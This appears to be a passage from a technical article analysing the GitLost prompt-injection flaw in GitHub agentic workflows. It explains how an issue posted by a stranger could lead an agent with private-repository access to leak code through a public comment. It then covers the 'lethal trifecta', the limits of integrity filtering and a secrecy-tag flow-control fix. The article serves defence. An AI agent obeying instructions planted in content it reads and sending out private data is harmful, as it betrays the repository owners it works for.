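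According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma advises treating users' text as untrusted, giving agents the fewest permissions they need, restricting what they can post publicly, and sanitising users' text before the agent reads it. Reducing permissions would have prevented this leak, but sanitising would probably have done little against a request in plain English.

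This pattern was known by May 2025, when Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* described how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue in a public repository to make an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server leak private information. Willison calls the conditions for this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The Levi workflow had all three. A separate write job restricts how information can leave, but a public comment can still leak it.

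### A rule that would not depend on the wording

Integrity filtering might have prevented GitLost. With the minimum integrity level set to "approved", the filter should remove a stranger's issue unless a maintainer has endorsed it. But the filter covers only what the agent fetches through GitHub's tools, so it would not help if the workflow copied the issue's text straight into the prompt. It would also leave the agent unable to answer strangers, which may be the agent's purpose.

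The filter was never meant to stop leaks. By 19 June 2026, more than two weeks before Noma published, GitHub Next had stated that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". It gave the reason as well. The filter is built on a security model called decentralised information flow control, in which every item, place and agent has two sets of tags. The secrecy set $S$ records where data came from, and the integrity set $I$ records how far to trust it. An agent $a$ may read an item $r$ only if

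$$S(r) \subseteq S(a) \quad \text{and} \quad I(r) \supseteq I(a),$$

and may write to a place $w$ only if

$$S(w) \supseteq S(a) \quad \text{and} \quad I(w) \subseteq I(a).$$

GitHub enforced the integrity half when it read data, but only recorded the secrecy half.

With the secrecy half enforced, the shop's agent could read the payment code only if its own secrecy set contained a tag for that repository, so $S(a) = \{\text{payment}\}$. The public plugin repository has no secrecy tags, so $S(w) = \varnothing$. The agent could write there only if $S(w)$ contained the payment tag, so the program would refuse the comment. It would do so whether the comment quoted, paraphrased or translated the code, because it never reads the text.

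It would also refuse "Thanks, we have fixed this", because an agent with the payment tag could not post anything in public, even if it had not opened a private file during that run. CaMeL's strict mode gives up usefulness for certainty in the same way. The shop could recover some usefulness with a typed field. One agent would read the private code and return only "fixed" or "not fixed", and a second agent without private access would write the reply. Someone would have to decide that this one answer may become public.

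GitHub has said that it intends to enforce secrecy too. It had earlier promised policies based on both a repository's visibility and the role of an item's author, and integrity filtering delivered the author-based part. Until GitHub adds the visibility-based part, owners can get much of its benefit from an existing setting. The filter's configuration lists the repositories an agent may read, so the shop can limit its plugin agent to the public one and give it a key that grants access to nothing else. If another task needs the private code, the shop can run a separate agent that has no permission to post in public.
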